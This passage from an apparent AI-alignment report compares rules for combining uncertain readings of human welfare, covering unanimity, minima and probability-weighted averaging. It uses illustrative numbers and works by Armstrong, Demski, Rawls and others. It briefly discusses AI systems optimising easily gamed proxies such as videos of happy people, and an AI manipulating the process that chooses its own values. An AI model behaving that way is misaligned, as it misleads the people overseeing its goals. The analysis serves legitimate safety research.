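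These are theoretical results about an idealised optimiser, and it is unclear how closely real systems will resemble it. In the same model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids disaster and produces valuable results. Developers who cannot list every candidate reading could therefore limit how far and how fast the AI changes things. Armstrong hopes that an AI able to detect splintering could also add new variables as it learns more.

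### When a wrong reading gets in

In Armstrong's example of happy humans and videos of happy humans, nobody would endorse the reading that rewards videos. Adding the logarithms of the two rewards protects the humans but also gives videos half the budget. Each added reading reduces the share left for the others. If reading i receives xᵢ of the budget, moving a small amount from reading i to reading j changes the sum of the logarithms by about 1/xⱼ − 1/xᵢ per unit moved, which is positive whenever j has less. The AI therefore does best by giving each of n readings 1/n of the budget. If only one of ten readings is right, it gets a tenth of the budget.

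The loss of welfare may be smaller than the loss of budget. If happiness grows with the square root of spending, half the budget produces about 71% of the possible happiness and a tenth produces about 32%. If an AI made the world a hundred times richer, a tenth of the budget would still be ten times what people have now. The strict minimum can be much more wasteful, since a wrong reading that is a thousand times harder to raise than the right one takes 99.9% of the budget.

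In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong concludes that including too many variables is usually safer than including too few. He distinguishes ordinary valuable things from necessary ones, such as the existence of conscious minds, and from potentially disastrous ones, such as suffering. An AI that misjudges how many of the candidates in each group really matter is off by roughly a constant factor, but one that omits a variable or puts it in the wrong group may sacrifice it entirely.

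This argument is about an average over possible utility functions and is weaker for the rules in this report. Under the unanimity rule, a wrong reading can block every change, as the ascetic reading did. Including doubtful readings is safe only if people can remove the bad ones later. That should be easy for the videos, since one question to the developers would settle it. It would be much harder for inherited custom, which some people sincerely believe in.

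### When a reading appears twice

Suppose the developers add a measure of daily mood that gives every option the same score as felt pleasure. The unanimity rule and the strict minimum do not change, because the copy rises, falls and reaches its lowest value exactly when the original does. The average does change:

| Option | Average of three readings | Average with pleasure counted twice |
|---|---|---|
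| Status quo | 5 | 5 |
| A: primary care | 6.33 | 6.25 |
| B: entertainment | 6 | 6.75 |
| C: education | 7 | 6.25 |
| D: quieter streets | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Adding one redundant measure of pleasure is enough to move the choice from the education programme to the entertainment. The soft minimum's choice can change too, because the rule gives each reading an equal share before it emphasises the low ones. At β = 0.1, the copy causes the same switch, but above about 0.16 the AI chooses primary care despite it. Duplicating the list of goods instead of pleasure raises the β at which primary care overtakes the education programme from 0.24 to 0.41.

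Copies also weaken the protection for every other reading. Gains elsewhere can make up for a loss of at most (ln n)/β on any one reading, and this limit rises with the number of readings, n. With β = 1, it goes from 1.1 points for three readings to 2.3 points for ten, so someone who wanted the AI to tolerate a bigger fall in friendship could add seven measures of pleasure without changing β. Under a sum of logarithms with a fixed budget, if the same videos satisfied ten versions of the video reward, ten elevenths of the money would go to those videos.

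Developers can avoid this by giving each reading an explicit weight and splitting that weight among its copies. In the soft minimum, these weights replace the equal shares 1/n, and gains elsewhere can make up for a loss of up to ln(1/w)/β on a reading with weight w. But someone has to decide which readings are copies, and most are only partly similar. Life satisfaction and happiness went together fairly closely in the 22-country survey, and could reasonably be treated as one reading or two.

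Near-copies also affect the strict minimum. Suppose ten surveys measure the same pleasure, each with an independent error of typically half a point. The lowest result will average about 0.8 points below the true value, so every option will seem to give less pleasure than it does. A worst-case rule would then give pleasure too much weight simply because researchers measured it more often.

### Criteria for admission

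The best way to manipulate the set of readings depends on the rule. Suppose a company wants the AI to choose its immersive entertainment. Under the unanimity rule, adding readings cannot help the company, so it has to get the list of goods removed. The entertainment raises both pleasure and satisfaction, so the rule would then permit it. Under the worst-case rule, the company could add a reading for novelty of experience that scores the entertainment 9, the education programme 2 and everything else 1. The entertainment would then have the highest minimum, 3, with no change in its score on the list of goods. This fails if the AI measures gains from the status quo, because the entertainment still loses two points on the list of goods.

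Clear criteria for admitting readings would make this kind of manipulation harder, but each obvious criterion has a weakness.

A reading should be included only if it agrees with clear judgments about ordinary cases, such as that recovering from an illness makes a life better. This excludes a reading satisfied by a program that prints "I am happy" forever, but not much else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then end far apart. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, because their systems grew out of such judgments. Carlsmith adds that even very similar views can diverge. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible and negative utilitarians want to eliminate suffering, so at the extreme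 the first group aims for a universe full of bliss and the second for an empty one.

A company can exploit this by defining a reading of welfare that matches pleasure in every recorded case but gives a score of 10 to anyone who uses its product for more than 15 hours a day. If nobody has done that yet, no recorded case contradicts the reading.

People could also test readings against unusual cases. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong imagines a factory whose AI maximises straight pieces of metal although the owner wants nails. The owner may not be able to define what she wants, but she knows that an AI making as much metal as possible would be worse than one doing nothing. That rules out any reading of her wishes on which maximum metal production would be excellent. A commenter replies that this adds little, because the AI could find a very different plan that produces just as much metal.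 For welfare, the most informative unusual cases are also often disputed. If developers rejected pleasure as a reading because it favours the experience machine, they would be deciding the dispute against hedonists, not just testing a reading.

**Simplicity.** The reading about 15 hours a day looks suspicious because it contains an odd exception, so developers could prefer readings with short definitions. But how short a definition is depends on which words are basic. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. In English, "grue" needs a longer definition than "green", but in a language with "grue" and a matching word "bleen" as basic terms, "green" needs the longer one. Neth compares this with choosing a utility function, because in both cases the mathematics works only after someone has chosen the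 right inputs. A company could coin a term such as "deep engagement" and present its reading as simple. Simplicity also favours crude readings, because clicks and smiles are easier to define than friendship.

**Endorsement.** Developers could admit a reading if enough experts or members of the public support it. The result depends on whom they ask, since inherited custom might have majority support in one region and almost none in another. It also depends on the threshold. A low threshold can give a small organised group a veto over everyone, while a high one excludes the readings of minorities and may exclude a popular idea that comes in several versions. If 30% of people hold some form of desire theory but split equally among six versions, none of them reaches a 10% threshold.

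An AI that runs the survey could influence the answers. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines AI systems that help choose their own values and may manipulate the process. Armstrong finds a full solution for systems that use probability distributions over utility functions, but notes that this may be too restrictive.

Developers could set a probability floor and include every reading that has, say, at least a 5% chance of being correct. If only one reading can be correct, this allows at most 20. The floor has the same problem with splitting, and it makes small differences matter too much. A reading at 5.1% gets a full veto while one at 4.9% gets none, although nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* similarly argues that it would be surprising if people could sort probability estimates only into plausible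 and implausible. The weighted soft minimum is a gradual alternative. With β = 1, gains on other readings can make up for a loss of at most 1.1 points on a reading with a weight of one third, and at most 4.6 points on a reading with a weight of 1%.

### Who should decide?

People still have to choose the threshold, the survey question or the list of experts that these criteria rely on. Under the unanimity rule, whoever chooses the candidate readings also decides which vetoes are possible. A company that sells the AI's services has a conflict of interest in this choice, and so does the AI if the choice determines what it may do. Both can still propose readings and explain their consequences, but the people who decide whether to admit or remove a reading must not profit from the result and must answer to those affected by it.

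Carlsmith gives a reason not to let any single group, however well-meaning, choose which readings to include. He says that arguments that an AI with slightly wrong values would produce a worthless future seem to apply to people too. If two thoughtful people each made their values systematic and pushed them to the extreme, they might be appalled by each other's results. He does not conclude that most people's values would lead to disaster, and he thinks many people would do far better than an arbitrary AI. But if even similar people might diverge, a set of readings that reflects only one group's outlook is likely to omit something that others care about deeply.

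People could agree on the set of candidate readings before they know which options the AI is considering, so that nobody can choose a reading to block or promote a particular project. They could admit a new reading quickly but let it lapse after a few years unless renewed, which would limit the damage from bad additions. Removing a reading could require wider agreement than adding one, because under the unanimity rule a removal allows the AI to lower something it used to protect.

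Another possibility is to apply disputed readings only to the people who hold them. Primary care could then go ahead in regions where few people value inherited custom, and communities that do value it could decide for themselves. This works less well for changes that affect everyone, such as a new kind of entertainment that no region can keep out. It also leaves open who speaks for a community. The elders who defend its customs may not need a clinic, and a young woman who would gladly give up those customs for better care might have no say in whether the reading applies to her.

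## Does the search for agreement favour only the goods that nobody disputes?

Even a well-chosen set of candidate readings may push an AI towards a narrow range of goods. Better health, safer streets, relief from pain and some spare income raise a person's pleasure, her satisfaction and her score on almost any list of goods. Other things people care about deeply score badly on at least one reading. A religious life may involve fasting and early rising, which lower felt pleasure. A girl who trains for years to become a violinist gives up much comfort and may never be satisfied with her playing. Someone who seeks solitude scores lower on any list that includes friendship. Critics object that an AI guided by agreement will supply plenty of health and safety but very little devotion, achievement or solitude.

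The objection contains three claims, which need different kinds of support. The first is that in each decision the AI passes over the best project on offer for one that nobody disputes. The second is that a long run of such decisions moves money and effort away from contested goods. The third is that people's values change to match whatever the AI measures.

The unanimity rule favours goods that nobody disputes, so in the running example it picks better primary care over the education programme. How much this matters depends on what people already have. A village without a clinic loses little by getting one before it gets a music school. Income is more closely linked to happiness among poor people than among richer ones, so undisputed goods probably bring smaller gains as people get richer, and people then give up more when only those goods are chosen.

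Agreement on a thin set of goods could eventually crowd out other goods. A story that Hersch tells in favour of compromise, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, can be extended to show how. Amy wants to watch basketball, Ben tennis and Casey relay racing. Amy likes games with balls, Ben likes games without physical contact, and Casey likes team sports, so they agree on volleyball. This is a good solution for one evening. But if the same procedure chose what everyone watched for years, and audience size decided which sports could pay coaches, basketball, tennis and relay racing would all decline, although each was somebody's favourite.

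### A ten-round illustration

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. An AI has 20 units of money to spend in each of ten rounds. Clinics and music schools both depend on this budget, and each starts with a stock of 100. Buildings wear out and teachers retire, so each stock shrinks by 10% a round unless new money replaces the loss. Before the AI takes over, people give 10 units to each, which keeps both stocks at 100.

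If U is the stock of clinics and C the stock of music schools, the three readings are

felt pleasure = U − 0.5C,
reported satisfaction = U + C,
list of goods = U + 2.5C.

The schools lower pleasure because practice is hard work, but they raise welfare on the other two readings. A unit of schools has the same average value across the three readings as a unit of clinics.

The AI tests each project against leaving the money unspent. Money for clinics passes because it raises every reading of welfare, while money for schools fails because it lowers pleasure. All 20 units therefore go to clinics in every round, and after t rounds C = 100 × 0.9^t and U = 200 − C.

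| Round | Clinics | Music schools | Felt pleasure | Reported satisfaction | List of goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 350 |
| 1 | 110 | 90 | 65 | 200 | 335 |
| 5 | 141 | 59 | 111 | 200 | 289 |
| 10 | 165 | 35 | 148 | 200 | 252 |

The schools lose almost two thirds of their stock, although nobody decided to close them. The score on the list of goods drops in every round, by 28% in total, even though developers chose the rule to protect every reading. This happens because the AI compares each project with leaving the money unspent, and clinics always do well in that comparison. The average of the three readings stays at 200 throughout, so anyone who watched only the average would see no change.

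The worst-case rule would be even worse for the schools. The lowest reading is pleasure, which equals 200 − 1.5C and so is highest when there are no schools.

The unanimity rule prevents the loss if the AI tests its whole budget against the previous round. Moving money from schools to clinics then lowers the list-of-goods score and fails the test, so the old equal split continues. If the budget grew by 2 units, the AI could give the schools at most about 1.3 of them, as long as the rest went to clinics. However, this version also preserves bad splits.

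A joint project that spends equally on clinics and schools would pass even when compared with leaving the money unspent. But under the safeguard suggested earlier for bundles, the AI first makes every change that passes on its own, so clinics would use up the budget before the AI considered any joint project. Whether clinics crowd out schools therefore depends heavily on how developers set up the test.

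The speed of decay matters too. With a loss of 2% a round, 82 units of the schools would remain after ten rounds, and with a loss of 30% only 3 would. Printed music lasts for centuries without much care, but a way of playing that teachers pass on to pupils can disappear in a generation. In the model, restoring the stock to 100 in the eleventh round would take about 69 units, less than the 100 that the AI had diverted. This is too optimistic, because the model lets money rebuild the schools at the old price, when no amount would be enough if the last good teachers had died.

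### Taylor's markers of well-being

The common ground may be wider than the objection assumes. Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, calls something a *marker* if every mainstream theory treats it as part of well-being, a reliable cause of it or a reliable sign of it. He counts a theory as mainstream if it is well established and widely held, which covers hedonist, desire, objective list, perfectionist and life satisfaction theories. Health qualifies because many objective lists include it and hedonists can agree that healthy people are generally happier.

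Taylor proposes nine markers: happiness, health, life satisfaction, success in one's central life goals, supportive relationships, personal development, leisure, adequate income and rewarding employment. Personal development and central goals leave room for the violinist, and a monk's devotion could count as success in his central goal. Taylor accepts that pursuing a goal may bring long periods of struggle and unhappiness, but he expects success to make people happier in general.

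Taylor can include goods that the unanimity rule blocks because his test only requires a marker to go with well-being most of the time, while the unanimity rule requires every reading to rise in the case at hand. This leniency means that markers can conflict. If a demanding course raises personal development and lowers happiness, for example, an AI cannot tell from the list what to do.

Taylor's main concern is measurement, and he thinks governments lose only a little detail by using a list that nobody has to reject. That seems right for a statistical office. But he warns those who want to act on the list that increasing a marker may not increase well-being. If people who smile often have higher well-being, but smiling itself does nothing for them, then smiles are a useful measure, yet giving people drugs that stimulate the facial nerves would be absurd. He also says that a marker should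 come off the list if it generally fails in some setting that matters for policy. A powerful AI could create such settings itself.

Hersch goes further, arguing that an approach that avoids choosing a theory gives no guidance where the theories disagree, which is where governments need it. A health minister may manage without a view of well-being as a whole, but a prime minister who divides money between health, education and defence needs one. Similarly, an AI that schedules appointments for one hospital may manage without such a view, but an AI that helps a person divide her days between work, friends, prayer and rest needs one, because a list of markers will often leave it without an answer.

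Hersch proposes a compromise in which well-being consists of *endorsed veridical experiences*. Something counts only if the person experiences it, approves of it and is not deceived about it. This excludes the experience machine and keeps the violinist's training, as long as she approves of it. The compromise still leaves out some contested goods. A scientist whose work leads to a cure gains nothing from the cure if she never hears about it, which Hersch finds reasonable. A believer's sense of God's presence would count only if it were not an illusion, and people disagree about whether it is.

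### Shared ground as a form of respect

Another defence works even if shared goods are not the most important ones. Rawls argued that political power over free and equal citizens should rest on reasons that they can all accept. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) describes a society in which opposing religious, philosophical and moral doctrines all support the same conception of political justice. A devout person might support religious freedom because forced worship is worthless, and a sceptic because nobody can prove which religion is true. Rawls thinks this diversity is permanent in a free society, and that only an oppressive state could keep everyone agreed on a single view of life. On this account, a government that pays for clinics but not monasteries is not judging that health matters more than prayer.

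Rawls's approach resembles the unanimity rule only loosely. He works out a conception of justice from ideas already present in democratic culture, rather than from what existing doctrines have in common, and hopes that people with different doctrines will come to support it. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, also requires any such conception to give basic liberties special priority over the general good. A person's freedom to become a monk therefore comes before any gain in average pleasure or health. Developers who want an AI to respect this priority would have to add it, because none of the three readings in the running example includes it.

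Rawls also limits his argument to a society's main political, social and economic institutions, and the duty to give shared reasons falls on judges, officials and candidates for office. The duty does not apply to the wider culture of civil society, "nor to media of any kind". An AI that allocates a public budget is doing an official's work, so Rawls's argument gives some support for using a rule based on agreement in that case. An AI that recommends books, teaches children and keeps people company is working in the wider culture. If it offered only what counted as good on every reading of welfare, it would impose the restraint expected of judges where Rawls wanted full and open discussion.

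Some liberals reject this restraint even for governments. Joseph Raz held that the state should actively promote good lives, as Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*. For someone who agrees with Raz, thin public decisions are a failure even if everyone accepts them.

### Can people pursue the contested goods themselves?

Rawls's conceptions of justice must also ensure that all citizens have enough *all-purpose means* to use their freedoms. Money and good health help the violinist, the monk and the hermit alike. An AI could therefore supply these means and leave people to pursue contested goods on their own.

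In the ten-round model, if the AI pays out its 20 units as spare income and people spend a share s of it on music schools, the stock of schools moves towards 200 × s. If people spend half, the stock stays at 100. If they spend a quarter, it falls to 67 after ten rounds and eventually settles near 50. When people have the money and freely prefer other things, the decline is hard to blame on the AI.

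Money is not always enough, though. An orchestra needs dozens of trained players and a congregation needs many worshippers, so one enthusiast with spare income can't keep either going. An AI that people use every day may also influence the share s. If its lessons, reminders and suggestions all favour undisputed goods, people will hear less about the others and spend less on them. Their choices would then be weak evidence that they did not want the schools.

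### Do people come to live by what is measured?

The claim about changed values is the hardest to support. The closest evidence concerns how policy can change the survey patterns it relies on, which economists call the Lucas critique. *Wellbeing public policy needs more theory* (Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2024) applies this critique to well-being. It criticises the argument that policy should support education, marriage and religion because they go with higher well-being in surveys.

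People who regularly attend religious services tend to be healthier and have more friends. Fabian and colleagues suggest that the cause may be belonging to a group that meets regularly, which a football club could also provide. An AI following the unanimity rule would have a reason to fund the football club, since it offers company without the disputed doctrine. Survey scores might stay high, but a believer who went to church to worship would not see football as a replacement.

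Fabian and colleagues also discuss the basketball player LeBron James, who skipped college to turn professional. Surveys link education with a sense of meaning, but he said that what mattered to him was winning a championship. An adviser who relied on the surveys and sent him to college might have delayed that.

These cases show how a measure can take the place of the good it stands for. They do not show that people stop wanting the good, but that conjecture is plausible. As the music schools shrink, fewer people learn to love music, so fewer report that they miss it. In the model, the schools' weight in reported satisfaction would fall from 1 towards 0. The AI would then find less support for the schools than when it started, partly because of its own earlier decisions. Developers could look for this by tracking whether the interests of people who use the AI narrow over time compared with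 those of similar people who do not.

### Floors with individual choice

Developers could limit all three kinds of loss by guaranteeing a minimum on every reading and letting people make their own choices above it. The threshold rule in the bottle experiments is similar but doesn't leave those choices to people. One reading would need to cover autonomy, because otherwise an AI could keep everyone well above the minimum in what Smith and colleagues call a "gilded cage".

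In the running example, a floor of 4 on each reading would let people choose the education programme, better primary care or quieter streets. It would exclude the immersive entertainment, which scores 3 on the list of goods. A floor of 4.5 would also exclude the education programme, and a floor of 3 would allow everything. Each reading can have its own floor, so developers don't need a common scale, but they have to justify every floor.

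A floor would still stop a hermit from living alone if it were set on the scores people actually reach, but not if it were set on what they are *able* to reach. Hersch uses a gallon of fuel to explain the underlying idea, which is Sen's. The fuel's owner can drive thirty miles, keep warm for three hours or get two dollars' worth of food, and her opportunities include all of these even though she can't do them all. A hermit who could have company and a lonely pensioner who could not may have the same score for friendship, but only the pensioner is below a floor on what people are able to reach.

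Floors also protect readings more reliably than they protect particular goods. In the ten-round model, a floor of 300 on the list of goods would take effect in the fourth round, and about 6.7 units a round would then keep the schools at 67. But if the budget doubled, clinics alone would eventually lift the list score to 400, and the floor would not protect the schools. To keep its music schools, a rich society would need a floor for them, or at least for the kind of achievement they make possible.

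### Using each person's own readings

The AI could also apply the unanimity rule to one person at a time, with a candidate set that she accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that even philosophers who think some activities are objectively better than others can agree that temperament and talent matter, so one person does well to concentrate on art and another on athletics. A student who cares about satisfaction and the list of goods but not about pleasure could take the education programme, which raises her scores on those two readings from 5 to 7 and from 5 to 10.

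Averages are a poor guide to such choices. Married people are more satisfied than others on average, but Fabian and colleagues cite a study in which people who rated their marriages as poor were much less satisfied than single people. They also cite a survey in which Japanese respondents put the most desirable level of happiness at 8.3 out of 10 on average. An AI that tried to raise everyone's happiness to 10 would give many of them something they didn't want.

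The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius defend a similar approach for governments, in which policy follows people's own values about their welfare. Hersch raises two difficulties. It is often unclear which values concern a person's own welfare and which concern other people, such as a mother's hopes for her son. Without a theory of well-being, nobody can tell when a person's values are mistaken, as they may be when she refuses medical treatment.

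The second difficulty, which is more serious for an AI, is that a person may be confident in the wrong reading. A woman who counts only pleasure would get the immersive entertainment, and if hedonism is false she might lose most of what makes her life good. The AI might even have influenced her to count only pleasure. One response is to use her own readings for choices she can easily reverse, such as an evening or a week of entertainment, and the full candidate set for choices she can't. Children have no settled readings yet, so the AI could use the full set for them too, and introduce them to contested goods they might later want.

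Some changes affect everyone, which limits personal readings in the same way as it limits applying disputed readings only to the people who hold them. If a new road affects 1,000 people and each has three readings, the unanimity rule imposes 3,000 conditions. For shared goods, it may be safer to leave some of the money outside the AI's control. Carlsmith observes that people have never all had the same values, and that they live together partly because checks and balances stop anyone from imposing theirs. If supporters of the music schools controlled 10 of the 20 units in the ten-round model, the schools would stay at 100 whatever rule the AI applied to the other 10.

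## Would it be better to weigh the readings by how likely each is to be right?

The unanimity rule gives every reading the same veto, whether people think it has a 60% chance of being right or a 2% chance. The strict minimum ignores these differences too. A probability-weighted rule uses them. If p(r) is the probability that reading r is the right one, an AI following this rule chooses the option x with the highest value of

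Σ p(r)·r(x).

In the table, felt pleasure has a range of probabilities, and the other two readings share the rest equally.

| Probability of pleasure | A: primary care | B: entertainment | C: education | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.40 | 5.40 | 7.60 | C |
| 44% | 6.28 | 6.48 | 6.52 | C |
| 45% | 6.28 | 6.53 | 6.48 | B |
| 70% | 6.15 | 7.65 | 5.35 | B |

Better primary care never has the highest average score, whatever probabilities the readings are given. A gamble with a 40% chance of the entertainment and a 60% chance of the education programme has expected scores of 6, 6.6 and 7.2, which are at least as high as primary care's 6, 6 and 7. One of the two must therefore always have a higher average than primary care. The choice can also depend on a very small difference in probability. Raising the probability of pleasure from 44% to 45% switches the choice from the education programme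 to the entertainment, which lowers the score on the list of goods from 10 to 3, and few people could say which of the two probabilities is closer to the truth.

### A robot with two possible goals

Armstrong (2019) defends averaging in *When Goodharting is optimal*, even when it produces such abrupt choices. In the example, a robot on a short row of squares can move one square or stay put on each turn. One candidate reward function gives it a point for every turn on the left-hand square, and the other gives it a point for every turn on the right-hand square. The robot is 50.1% confident in the left and 49.9% confident in the right, so it goes left and stays there forever, and the right-hand reward has no effect on its behaviour.

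To see why he calls this optimal, imagine two people, one who wants the robot on the left and one who wants it on the right. If it moves back and forth through the middle for 100 turns, each person gets about 25 points. If it commits to the more likely side, and neither person yet knows which side that is, each has an even chance of about 100 points or nothing, worth 50 on average. Both would choose commitment before finding out. The person on the losing side would object only after learning the probabilities.

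A robot that crossed the row once, halfway through, would give each person nearly 50 points. So the example shows that commitment is at least as good as sharing, but not that it is much better. The example also assumes that each person values a 50% chance of getting everything as much as a guaranteed half. That is reasonable for points on a square but much less so for friendship or health.

### When committing to one goal goes wrong

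Armstrong lists several ways in which real goals can differ from the robot's. The simplest mistake is to maximise the most probable reading instead of the average weighted by probability. If pleasure has a probability of 40% and the other readings 30% each, an AI that looked only at pleasure would choose the entertainment, even though the education programme has the higher average, 6.7 to 6.3.

The right reading may also start with too low a probability. Learning systems often favour simple hypotheses, and a good account of human flourishing is unlikely to be simple. If each extra bit of description halves a reading's starting probability, a reading that needs 20 more bits than a cruder one starts about a million times less likely. A reading left out of the candidate set gets no weight. Armstrong thinks the bias against the right reading is the hardest of these problems to rule out.

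Weighting readings by probability can neglect one that is right and probable if its reward is hard to raise. In the earlier example, a unit of resources adds 1 to the reward for happy humans or 1,000 to the reward for videos. Even if the AI gives the video reading a probability of only 1%, a unit spent on videos adds 10 to the weighted average and one spent on people adds 0.99, so all the resources go to videos. An AI that considers many readings will probably include a few whose rewards are very easy to raise, and its effort will go to those. Normalisation prevents this but introduces the distortions already described.

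The last difference is diminishing returns. In a second version of the robot example, a turn on a square where the robot has already spent n turns earns 1/(ln n + 1) points instead of 1. After 100 turns, the next is worth about 0.18. Even for a robot that is 90% confident in the left, a first turn on the right is worth more in expectation after about 3,000 turns on the left. Armstrong shows that if the robot also counts later rewards for slightly less than earlier ones, it keeps returning to both squares, whatever the probabilities. He thinks this explains much of our fear of single-minded AI. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both, but a simple weighted sum can give them the same score.

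### The shape of the trade-offs

Whether a small error in the probabilities matters depends on the *trade-off frontier*, the set of options for which no reading can rise unless another falls. Suppose an AI divides a budget between two readings, and each rises with the square root of what the AI spends on it. The frontier then bulges outwards, because an even split gives each reading 71% of its maximum. If the first reading has probability p, the best share for it is

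p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

A reading with a 50.1% chance of being right gets 50.2% of the budget, and at 49.9% it gets 49.8%, so an error of this size hardly changes the split. If welfare under each reading instead rose in direct proportion to spending, the frontier would be a straight line, and the same error would move the whole budget from one reading to the other.

A bulging frontier protects unlikely readings only modestly. If one reading is 90% likely to be right, the other receives 1.2% of the budget, though that is enough to bring it to 11% of its maximum.

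The frontier in the running example has a dent. Primary care is a reasonable middle option, but it scores lower than a gamble between the two extremes, so averaging always picks an extreme. Armstrong says that dents are more likely when the goals oppose each other, such as keeping people happy and the negative utilitarian aim of reducing suffering, than when they only compete for resources. Averaging works much better when the goals can share a solution. If the robot can also reach a square worth 0.7 points on one reward and 0.5 on the other, it goes there, because the expected 0.6 is higher than the 0.501 from the left-hand square.

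### Armstrong's case against the minimum

By 2021, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong was arguing that averaging is usually safer than taking a strict minimum. He again uses his ordinary, necessary and potentially disastrous variables. The AI knows how many variables in each group matter but not which ones. Each possible set of variables that matter gives a different utility function, and the AI can either average these functions or maximise the lowest of them.

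Averaging the readings and taking their minimum differ most over things that might be necessary for a good life. Suppose exactly one of 100 conditions is necessary, each is equally likely to be the one, and a life that meets it is worth 1,000. If one condition fails, there is a 1% chance that it was the necessary one, so the average drops to 990. The minimum drops to 0, because life is worthless if that condition was the necessary one.

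Once the minimum is 0, maximising it leads to terrible decisions. An AI that maximises the minimum would accept a plan that cuts the value of everything else from 1,000 to 1 in return for a one-in-a-million chance of repairing the failed condition, because the plan can't lower the minimum any further and might raise it to 1. An AI that maximises the average would refuse, because the plan cuts the average from 990 to about 1.

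The worst-case rule can have the same fault with ordinary readings of welfare, as when it prefers scores of (4.1, 4.1, 4.1) to (4, 9, 9).

For possible disasters, such as suffering, the two methods behave similarly. Armstrong gives these variables a penalty that grows exponentially, and a large enough penalty is still enormous after the AI multiplies it by 1%. So averaging can be very cautious if the functions being averaged include steep losses.

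This is the basis of his more general claim that any good reason for using a minimum can become part of the average. Someone who worries that averaging will allow a disaster can say how bad the disaster would be and how likely it is, which turns the worry into a specific claim that others can dispute. In the running example, suppose there is a chance q that a life with any reading below 5 is 10 points worse than its average. The education programme and the entertainment both have a reading below 5, so each loses 10q points in expectation. Primary care loses nothing and becomes the choice once q exceeds about 7%.

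Even vague knowledge can help. Suppose an AI expects a plan to score 100 on a stand-in for welfare, and true welfare is equally likely to be 150 points higher or lower. The average is still 100, so the AI goes ahead. If it also knows that pushing the stand-in this far would leave people worse off than doing nothing, it can rule out the higher value. True welfare must then be −50, so doing nothing is better. This applies the nail factory reasoning from *All I know is Goodhart* to an average.

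Armstrong says his 2021 argument is not fully proven. He also admits the comparison was a little unfair, because he designed the average with care but took the minimum of the same functions without adjusting them. The minimum may also have a practical advantage if people make more mistakes writing down every trade-off than following a blunt rule.

### When an opponent chooses the unknowns

A commenter on the 2021 post objects that averaging can be wrong when someone hostile decides which possibility is true. The commenter's example is a vehicle crossing an area where an enemy has buried a limited number of landmines. Probabilities are enough if the driver can predict where the mines are. If she can't, but knows the enemy wants to hit her, she needs game theory, and the natural approach is to plan for the worst distribution of mines.

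In a simple version, a driver must choose between two roads, one of which is mined. Based on past attacks, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the mine is on the northern road, so she takes the southern one. An enemy who knows how she reasons puts the mine on the southern road and hits her every time. If she tosses a coin instead, she hits the mine half the time wherever the enemy puts it. No other method guarantees her better odds.

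Other people may choose the options that an AI considers, even though no adversary decides which reading of welfare is right. If a company knows that the AI gives the list of goods a weight of only 10%, it can design products that slightly raise pleasure and satisfaction but badly damage friendship and health. Any reading with a low weight can be exploited in this way. A rule that judges each option by the reading on which it does worst removes that opportunity, at least for readings in the candidate set.

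An AI's own search for good options can have the same effect without any hostile intent. Suppose it compares 900 familiar options, all truly worth 5, with 100 strange ones, all truly worth 3. Its estimates are typically off by 0.3 points for familiar options and by 2 points for strange ones. The highest estimate will be about 6 among the familiar options and about 8 among the strange ones, so the AI picks a strange option and people get 3. Choosing the option with the highest estimate favors options whose value is overestimated. Sören Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, compares the problem to adversarial examples, which are inputs that people construct to fool a neural network. An AI that searches for the situation with the highest estimated value, when a network produces the estimates, is doing much the same thing.

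*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which pursuing a measure too hard can fail. Some failures need an opponent, while others come from ordinary error or from extreme conditions in which an old relationship no longer holds. The distinction matters because an AI that knew how unreliable its estimates were could fix the example above by averaging, which would discount the apparent 8 back towards 3. To do this, it would need accurate probabilities for the kind of option it has seldom seen.

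### Demski's objection

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski answers Armstrong's early arguments by asking why a mixture of flawed goals should be safer to pursue than a single flawed goal, since the mixture is itself not quite right. It may be closer to the truth, and so hold up for longer, but Demski doubts that this is enough once an AI searches very hard.

He also questions how well weighting by probability protects the right reading. Suppose ten readings are equally likely, each on a scale from 0 to 10. An option that scores 10 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth averages 9, which beats an option that scores 8 on all ten. If the tenth reading is the right one, the AI has chosen the worst possible result. A probability of 10% sets how much a reading counts when the AI trades it against the others, but doesn't reserve a tenth of the resources for it. On a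 common scale, a reading is guaranteed a score above 0 only if its probability is above one half.

Armstrong replied that this holds only when welfare rises in proportion to resources. If losing something essential counts as −100 instead of 0 on the tenth reading, the lopsided option averages −1 and the AI rejects it. Demski accepted that such information helps but was unsure whether it fully solves the problem. He mentioned a weighted product as an alternative, with each score raised to the power of its probability. Like the plain product, it gives 0 to any option that scores 0 on any reading. If the lopsided option scored 1 on the tenth reading, its weighted product would be 7.94, just below the balanced option's 8. Demski expected this proposal to have problems too.

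He also worries about what a probability distribution leaves out. The usual guarantees for this kind of reasoning assume that one of the hypotheses is true, but there may be no exact formula for human values. An AI can learn to correct errors it makes repeatedly, such as rating a type of option too highly, but it gets little practice with extreme options.

A commenter replied that the set need not contain the right reading, as long as some reading in it would rule out every option that the right one would rule out. That is a good reason to include varied readings, but it supports the unanimity rule more than averaging. In an average, high scores on the other readings can outweigh a low score on the one that would rule an option out.

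Demski sees more promise in limiting how hard the AI searches. One method, *quantilisation*, has the AI choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of an ordinary range of plans. If 1 ordinary plan in 10,000 is a disaster that looks excellent, an AI choosing from the top 10% has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a disaster. An AI that always took the highest-scoring plan might pick one every time. Developers could narrow the selection as they became more confident about the goal, but they would need a range of plans that was mostly safe to begin with.

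### Learning which reading is right

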